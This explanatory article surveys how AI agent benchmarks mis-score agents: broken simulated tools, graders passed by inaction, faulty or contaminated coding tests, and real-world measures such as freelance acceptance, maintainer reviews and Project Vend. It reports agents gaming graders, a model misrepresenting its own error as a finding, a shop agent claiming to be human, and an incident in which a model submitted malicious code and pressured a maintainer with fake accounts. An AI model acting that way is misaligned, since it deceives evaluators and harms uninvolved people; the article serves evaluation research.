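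In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, an agent can use a tool to sell a customer extra mobile data, which the benchmark calls refuelling. According to its description, the tool requires an active phone line, but the developers commented out the check for this in the code. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tried the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 GB of data, created an $80 bill and returned a success message.

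A defect like this may not make any score wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues call a task exposed if its grader reads data that the defective tool could have got wrong. A run reaches the defect only if the agent uses the tool under the conditions that trigger it, in this case on an inactive line. The verdict changes only if the grader would have returned a different result with a correct tool.

In telecom, 1,135 of the full set of 2,285 generated tasks are exposed to the defect. τ²-bench's own paper evaluated about 114 of the 2,285. No reference solution reaches the defect. The reference solutions to 1,120 tasks include a refuel, and all of them make the same call on an active line.

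The researchers therefore built runs that reach it by suspending the line just before the refuel in the 1,120 reference solutions. In a second version, they also reactivated the line afterwards. They ran both versions with the original tool and with a repaired one that rejects inactive lines.

| Constructed run | Passes with the defective tool | Passes with the repaired tool |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend, refuel | 312 of 1,120 | 0 of 1,120 |
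| Suspend, refuel, reactivate | 1,120 of 1,120 | 0 of 1,120 |

In the second version, every run with the defective tool passes because the line ends up active with the right amount of data. With the repaired tool, every run fails because the tool rejects the refuel and the data is missing. Those failures are defensible if the test is whether the customer got the data. The passes are harder to defend because the agent reached the right state through a sale that the tool's description forbids. In the first version, 808 runs failed even with the defective tool because the suspended line violated other conditions.

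The researchers built the 1,120 runs themselves, so the figure doesn't mean that 1,120 published verdicts are wrong. It is unknown how often agents try to refuel a suspended line in practice. If they never do, the defect doesn't affect the leaderboard.

τ²-bench's airline tasks show how little an exposure count can mean. All 50 count as exposed to the defect in the cancellation tool, because the grader compares the whole database and would register any missing seat. Yet only seven reference solutions cancel a reservation. The grader also produces the expected database by running the reference solution with the same defective tool. If the agent makes the same cancellation, both databases lack the same seats, and they match.

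### Passing by doing nothing

A grader can also give a wrong verdict when all the tools work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Some of its simulated customers ask for things the company's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state, so it passes too.

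Tasks that require inaction make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that only sends empty replies therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of a GPT-4o agent with 35%. The GPT-4o agent scored lower because it failed some of the tasks that require inaction and solved too few others to make up for them.

The final database looks the same after a justified refusal as after a crash. To tell them apart, the grader would have to read the reply or check that the agent had looked up the ticket. A simpler precaution is to run an agent that does nothing and publish its score next to the others. Readers would then know that an agent can score 38 points on this airline set by doing nothing.

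Zhu and colleagues turned this and similar cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Another covers outcome validity, meaning that a pass shows the agent did the task. Of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

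These faults can raise or lower scores. In KernelBench, agents write programs for graphics chips, and the benchmark tests the programs on random numbers. The tests varied the numbers but not the size or memory layout of the data, so programs that would fail on other data could pass. This inflated the share of programs scored as correct by about 31 points. In OSWorld's browser section, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

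### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be the repaired version of SWE-bench. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original and kept 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on the repaired version.

One reason was that the tests reject correct repairs. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

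| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests cover features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the original programmer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The tests import it by that name, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct repair fails if it gives the function a different name. In another, the original change fixed three bugs but the description covers only one, so a model that fixes only that bug fails the tests for the other two.

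The audit found faults in about 82 of the 138 problems, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. The 59.4% rate within the audit can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. If those 82 problems can be solved only by luck, a model could legitimately score at most around 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

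The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning included a note that the parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of the software.

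The two problems reinforce each other. When a test requires a name that the task description doesn't give, a model that has memorized the name passes and one that can only reason from the description fails, so score gains can come from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After further checks, AI agents supervised by humans counted 200 as broken, and engineers counted 249 in a separate review.

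The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones, because they fail only 19.7% of all tasks. One explanation is that some tests cover too little of the requested feature, a fault OpenAI lists, so incomplete work can pass. Models may also guess or remember unstated requirements.

### When the errors are larger than the gaps

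OpenAI looked mainly at SWE-bench Verified problems that a model failed, so its audit was well suited to finding false fails. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, used strengthened tests to look for false passes. For the median agent in the top 30, these tests rejected 17.7% of the repairs that had passed the official ones. At that rate, an agent with an official score of 78% would fall to about 64% (0.78 × 0.823 ≈ 0.64). Dong and colleagues treat the strengthened tests as correct, but these could also contain mistakes.

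The rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% between agents, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores. When the researchers deleted the same share of passes at random, about 8 pairs also reversed, so the order of close neighbours was mostly noise both before and after the correction.

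Better tests still made a difference to larger groups of agents. On the official scores, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, but after the correction the leading group had five members.

Dong and colleagues re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks in all. They found a second problem in benchmarks that measure a quantity such as speed, where a pass/fail grader discards how far an agent exceeded the standard. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests, and its official score separates the top ten models into three groups. When the researchers instead counted beating the median human contestant as a pass, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became indistinguishable.

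Raising the bar only moves the problem. With the contest winner as the standard, the best newer models separated again, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every task. Dong and colleagues propose graded credit instead:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base))).

J is the measured quantity, J_base is its baseline value, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference solution. G is 1 if the work passes a basic check and 0 otherwise. Suppose a database query takes 100 seconds at first and 25 seconds in the reference solution. An agent that cuts the time to 50 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that reaches 12.5 seconds scores 1.5. Each halving of the time adds 0.5 to the score, up to a maximum of 3.

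In a new test on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, three models tied on pass/fail. On one task, all their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting program, compared with 1.3 times for the other two models' solutions.

Finer scores don't help most benchmarks that check a final state. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. A flight booking, for example, is either right or wrong, so a finer score can't make up for a faulty check. For those benchmarks, the researchers recommend strengthening the checks, adding tasks or attempts, and grouping statistically tied agents instead of giving them exact ranks.

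### High scores without the work

An agent can also exploit a faulty grader. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes an agent built to do this, which scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a task. Zhu and colleagues had earlier shown that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, because its developers had not properly isolated the tests from the agent.

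These results show what the graders would accept, but they don't show that the models on the leaderboards obtained their scores this way. There is separate evidence that this sometimes happens without anyone intending it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that agents can use their tools to cheat in its evaluations, and it built software to search old transcripts for such cases. Among their 156 runs, Dong and colleagues found two in which a model passed by gaming the test. They noticed both because the measured quantity was unusual, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

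An agent can get an undeserved pass without trying to cheat. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separately records what shortcut a benchmark left open, how far the agent used it and whether the score still supports a claim about ability. The agent may have ignored the shortcut, found it by accident or built its whole solution around it. The paper counts a misleading score as a measurement failure in all of these cases.

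An agent can reach the right final state but break the rules along the way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites research that found this in 27% to 78% of reported successes. The paper proposes rechecking a benchmark's recorded scores using the saved run, the grading code and repeated attempts. This would catch passes that the benchmark's own grader doesn't reproduce, but it requires developers to save much more than a final score.

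### Repairs and who has made them

For tools, Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that graders read the stored record after a write, and that developers disclose every simplification where the agent can see it. MedAgentBench's developers could easily make this disclosure by replacing the success message with a notice that the system has checked the request but not carried it out. The score would still measure only the request, but agents would no longer receive false information.

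For graders, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that a check should test exactly what the task states, and that developers should try it on correct and incorrect solutions. Correct solutions would expose a test that requires `get_annotation`, and an empty run would expose the τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) proposes automated audits before release and warns that a single human review isn't enough. SWE-bench Verified supports that warning, since flaws remained after three engineers had reviewed every problem.

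CAISI recommends closing loopholes in tasks, stating clearly what agents may do, and reviewing transcripts for cheating. OpenAI now favours new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Tests in public code repositories were written to check one particular change, so they often reject other solutions to the same problem.

Several maintainers have already repaired tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, released in May. Some had depended on outside software that later changed, some gave agents too little computing power or time, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, gained 12.1% from the fixes, so its earlier score partly reflected faults in the benchmark. Dong and colleagues analysed version 2.0, and some ties in that version might not persist in 2.1.

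Sierra has revised the airline, retail and telecom tasks of its τ-bench family. Its *𝜏³-Bench* says the update corrects wrong expected actions, removes ambiguities and tightens the grading, with many of the fixes coming from Amazon and Anthropic. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates the release to March 2026. A Princeton University leaderboard removed faulty tasks from the original airline set instead of correcting them. *τ-bench (airline, original)* acknowledges known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. The remaining answers are more trustworthy, but each task now accounts for almost four points of the score.

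Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws. Its grader had counted signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack worked, inflating the results by 32.5 points. The main response to problems with SWE-bench Verified has been to stop relying on it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still shows results but labels the benchmark "Flawed".

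The defects in simulated tools have received less attention. Sierra revised tasks and grading, but the refuelling defect was still in the current code when Bellibatlu and colleagues checked it on September 12, 2026. That day they sent their findings and proposed repairs to the maintainers of τ²-bench, MedAgentBench and AgentDojo, and on September 24 they sent AgentDojo's maintainers the additional findings. Their paper records no replies. They couldn't report the defect in the Venmo tool to MM-ToolSandbox's maintainers because the project doesn't accept outside reports. *MedAgentBench v2*, by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, describes better prompts, new tools and a memory for the agent, but these don't make the original benchmark's write requests take effect.

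## Measuring effects outside the test environment

A state check can confirm that a report is in the right folder, but not that anyone would use it. Some researchers ask whether a person who needs the work would accept it, and a few let an agent deal with real customers and money. Acceptance is much easier to study than real transactions, though most studies of it use a stand-in for the client.

### Freelance projects and the "reasonable client"

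The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that human professionals have already completed. They include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio production and data analysis. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected most of the projects from freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

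The agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a "reasonable client" would accept it.

The evaluators make one overall judgment instead of filling in a checklist. In early trials, Mazeika and colleagues found that work could meet the items on a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average.

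In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Many failures were obvious, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Across the agents' work, 35.7% of deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree about as often:

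0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94.

The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether evaluators agree on good work. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that had passed, which helps catch false passes. They expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

That matters more now because agents pass much more often. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, or about 99 of the 240 projects.

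The increase reflects changes to the test setup as well as better models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center found the reviewer especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

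The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken a professional longer. The agents still could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

### A judge that couldn't open the file

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with a model judge. The judge opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied the judge to two newer models.

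| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

These figures put limits on the judge's rate of false passes. On the earlier models it can have passed at most about 3% of the failed work, because it passed only about 3% of all work. On GPT-5.5's work, even if it accepted every real success, it must have passed at least

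(17.9 − 6.25) / (100 − 6.25) ≈ 12%

of the failures. The judge's false-pass rate was therefore about four times as high on the newer model, or more. Calibrating a judge on old agents did not make it accurate on new ones, the same problem that Li found with code repairs.

In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model without textures, then used an image generator to make the attractive picture. To catch this, an automated judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, and models are still weak at operating such software. Even so, the judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could help track relative progress.

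### Dollars that nobody paid

Mazeika and colleagues also report "dollars earned", the sum of what the professionals charged for the projects that an agent completed. Nobody pays the agent this money, so the figure is not a real-world outcome. Manus completed six projects worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. This is about half its automation rate because it mostly succeeded on cheaper projects.

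Another RLI measure, autoflation, is the fall in the price of the whole set of projects when a buyer takes the cheapest acceptable option for each:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable prices) / (sum of the human prices).

Suppose people charge $200 for one project and $1,000 for another. An agent completes the first for $50 and fails the second. The buyer pays $1,050 instead of $1,200, so autoflation is 12.5%, although the agent completed half the projects. The formula leaves out the cost of checking which work is acceptable. A real buyer would have to inspect the failed project too, and might notice the problem only after a deadline had passed.

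Acceptance rates also depend heavily on which work the researchers choose. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, uses realistic tasks from many occupations and compares the results with experts' work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with experts on GDPval, while AI's economic effects remained muted. On the RLI, the same model completed 2.5% of projects. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work common to many professions, such as writing and web research, whereas the RLI has much more design, video and 3D work. Neither result measures how often clients in general would accept an agent's work.

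### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers would merge

In an open-source project, a maintainer reviews a proposed change and either merges it into the main version or asks for revisions. SWE-bench Verified judges patches with automated tests instead. To see how much the two methods differ, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review patches that had been through those tests.

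METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers 95 issues from three projects and patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before.

The agents passed the automated tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 55.8%. The maintainers would have merged the patches from about 21% of attempts, which is 34.9 percentage points lower. That amounts to about 37% of the patches that passed the tests.

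The maintainers would also have merged only 68% of the human patches, which their own projects had already accepted. METR treats these rejections as noise in the reviews and adjusts for it by dividing the agents' 37% by the human 68%. The result is about 55%, so METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the adjusted figure for the agents could be between about 46% and 68%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The conclusion that the tests are too generous holds at either end of the range.

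Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which the tests had missed. They rejected others that worked, as the tests had shown, because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and that GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

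METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A check of 31 such patches, from 27 issues, found only one issue where a valid patch had failed. OpenAI's audit found a much higher rate of faulty tests, but the two results aren't directly comparable, partly because a patch that fails a faulty test can still be wrong.

The reviewers were real maintainers, but their decisions were hypothetical, since the issues were old and no code entered a project. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. They also ignored missing tests, which made the review easier for the agents, but each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study measures whether maintainers would accept the first submission from models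 that are now more than a year old.

### A maintainer's judgment written down in advance

Paying maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow, so FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, has them write down their standards beforehand. For each patch, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Introducing FrontierCode*, "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works on a real open-source issue in a container, then hidden tests and a scoring guide written by a maintainer determine the result. The guide covers correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions.

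The score therefore reflects a maintainer's standards, but no maintainer decides whether to accept the patch. A patch can be penalised only for problems that the guide's author anticipated or described in general terms. Mazeika and colleagues gave up checklists for that reason, though a project's coding conventions are probably easier to write down than what makes a design good.

Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Anthropic's comparison from November has scores for the same models on this version and on the RLI:

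| Model | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 32.4% |

The models rank in the same order on freelance projects and on code, but the gaps between them differ. Claude Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Claude Opus 5.5, yet led it by only 3.6 points on code. The smaller gaps on the RLI may be due to chance, since the half-point difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a single project.

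### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work, so it doesn't have to imagine a client. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores models by the share of the requirements for a human employee that they met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The 65% therefore measures partial quality rather than the share of tasks completed acceptably.

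One missing part can make the rest of an agent's work worthless. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A checklist might give credit for a completed experiment, a table of results and a clear write-up, but the finding would mislead anyone who relied on it.

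Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had come out by the November round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre, so the verdict depends partly on whether the agent is supposed to replace an employee or a contractor.

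Epoch is the intended user of this kind of work, so its judgment is better evidence that the work is acceptable than an outsider's guess about what a reasonable client would accept. However, the evidence covers only one organisation and 11 tasks, and Epoch's employees could be strict when judging a possible replacement for themselves.

The clearest case of Epoch accepting an agent's work involves a task that the score leaves out. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now uses an agent to partly automate this step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI can already do keeps the average down, so the score understates how much of Epoch's work models can handle.

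### A shop with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent's actions affected real people and involved real money. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in long-running, autonomous work. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout.

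The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to manage the stock and set prices. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes its instruction to "generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through Slack, the office chat service.

The main result was that the shop lost money over time, according to Anthropic. Employees goaded the agent into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point the agent claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

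A check of individual actions could have missed much of this. Suppose the agent buys a cube for $80 and sells it for $60. The customer has the cube, the payment has arrived and the stock record is correct, so every part of the sale passes a state check, and the loss appears only in the shop's balance.

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated counterpart to the office shop, also tracks a balance. Researchers can restart the simulated business from the same position and compare many models under equal conditions. But simulated customers can do only what the simulation allows. Some customers in the office enjoyed talking the shopkeeper into a bad deal, and a developer would have had to anticipate that behavior to include it in a simulation.

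These customers weren't typical either. They worked for the company that had built the model, they knew they were taking part in an experiment, and some wanted it to go wrong. Ordinary shoppers might put less effort into misleading the agent and have less patience with its mistakes.

For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and changed how the shop worked. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes one addition, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable.

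The profit alone doesn't show how much the new model, the CEO or the other changes contributed. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed to run several similar shops and change one thing in each. Andon Labs also handled the logistics, so the balance depended partly on people. ThinkingBox can repeat a workflow 20 times, but Project Vend produced only one real history. That history is good evidence of what can happen to an agent in a shop, but it isn't enough to estimate reliably how often it happens.

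### Why most benchmarks stop earlier

Real actions are hard to repeat because many of them are hard to undo. If ClawBench didn't block the final request, its runs could leave restaurants with unwanted orders and employers with unwanted applications. A restaurant would still have cooked a refunded meal, and a recruiter couldn't get back the time spent on a fictitious applicant.

People outside the test environment haven't agreed to take part, and an agent may treat them badly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario,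 telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. In a closed environment, the same behaviour would still have been a failed safety test, but it could not have harmed anyone.

Some results also take too long to appear. Mazeika and colleagues left out search engine optimisation, which is meant to move a website up in search results, because evaluators would have had to wait for the effect. Similarly, the meeting invitation can reach Bob within seconds, but nobody knows until 3 p.m. whether he will come. If he doesn't, the agent's message may have been confusing, or he may have missed his train.

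Conditions change while researchers wait for results, as when a shop's suppliers raise their prices or a website's buttons move. METR points out that maintainers' standards may also shift as agents write and review more code, so the same patch could be acceptable one year and not the next. The RLI avoids this problem by comparing every agent's output with the same finished work, but it leaves out the original client.

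Human judgment is expensive even without a real client. Three evaluations of 11.4 minutes for each of 240 projects add up to about 137 hours of work per model:

3 × 11.4 × 240 / 60 ≈ 137.

Running the agents also costs money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, three-quarters of what the median project had cost when a person did it. If every project reached that limit, the total would be $36,000.

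These obstacles affect which tasks a benchmark includes. The RLI excludes work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, so an agent could score 100% and still be a poor freelancer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, another test of professional work. They expect progress on all three to come with practical usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

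### More code, fewer releases

Researchers can also measure what people produce with agents in ordinary use, but they then have to choose which output to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

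At the upper figure, a group of programmers would go from 100 units of activity and 100 releases to 280 units and 130 releases. Each release would involve more than twice as much activity. A benchmark that counted finished coding tasks would record something close to the increase in activity, while users would notice at most the increase in releases.

The extra activity may still be useful if programmers test more ideas before a release or put more into each one. But code also has to pass review, fit with other people's changes and be worth releasing. Code written faster by an agent doesn't automatically meet those requirements sooner. Downloads depend on still more factors, including how many people want another program.

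METR had seen a sharper divergence between benchmark scores and real-world results in early 2025, when it found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, even though the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now considers the slowdown slightly less surprising because many patches that pass the tests are ones a maintainer would not merge as submitted.
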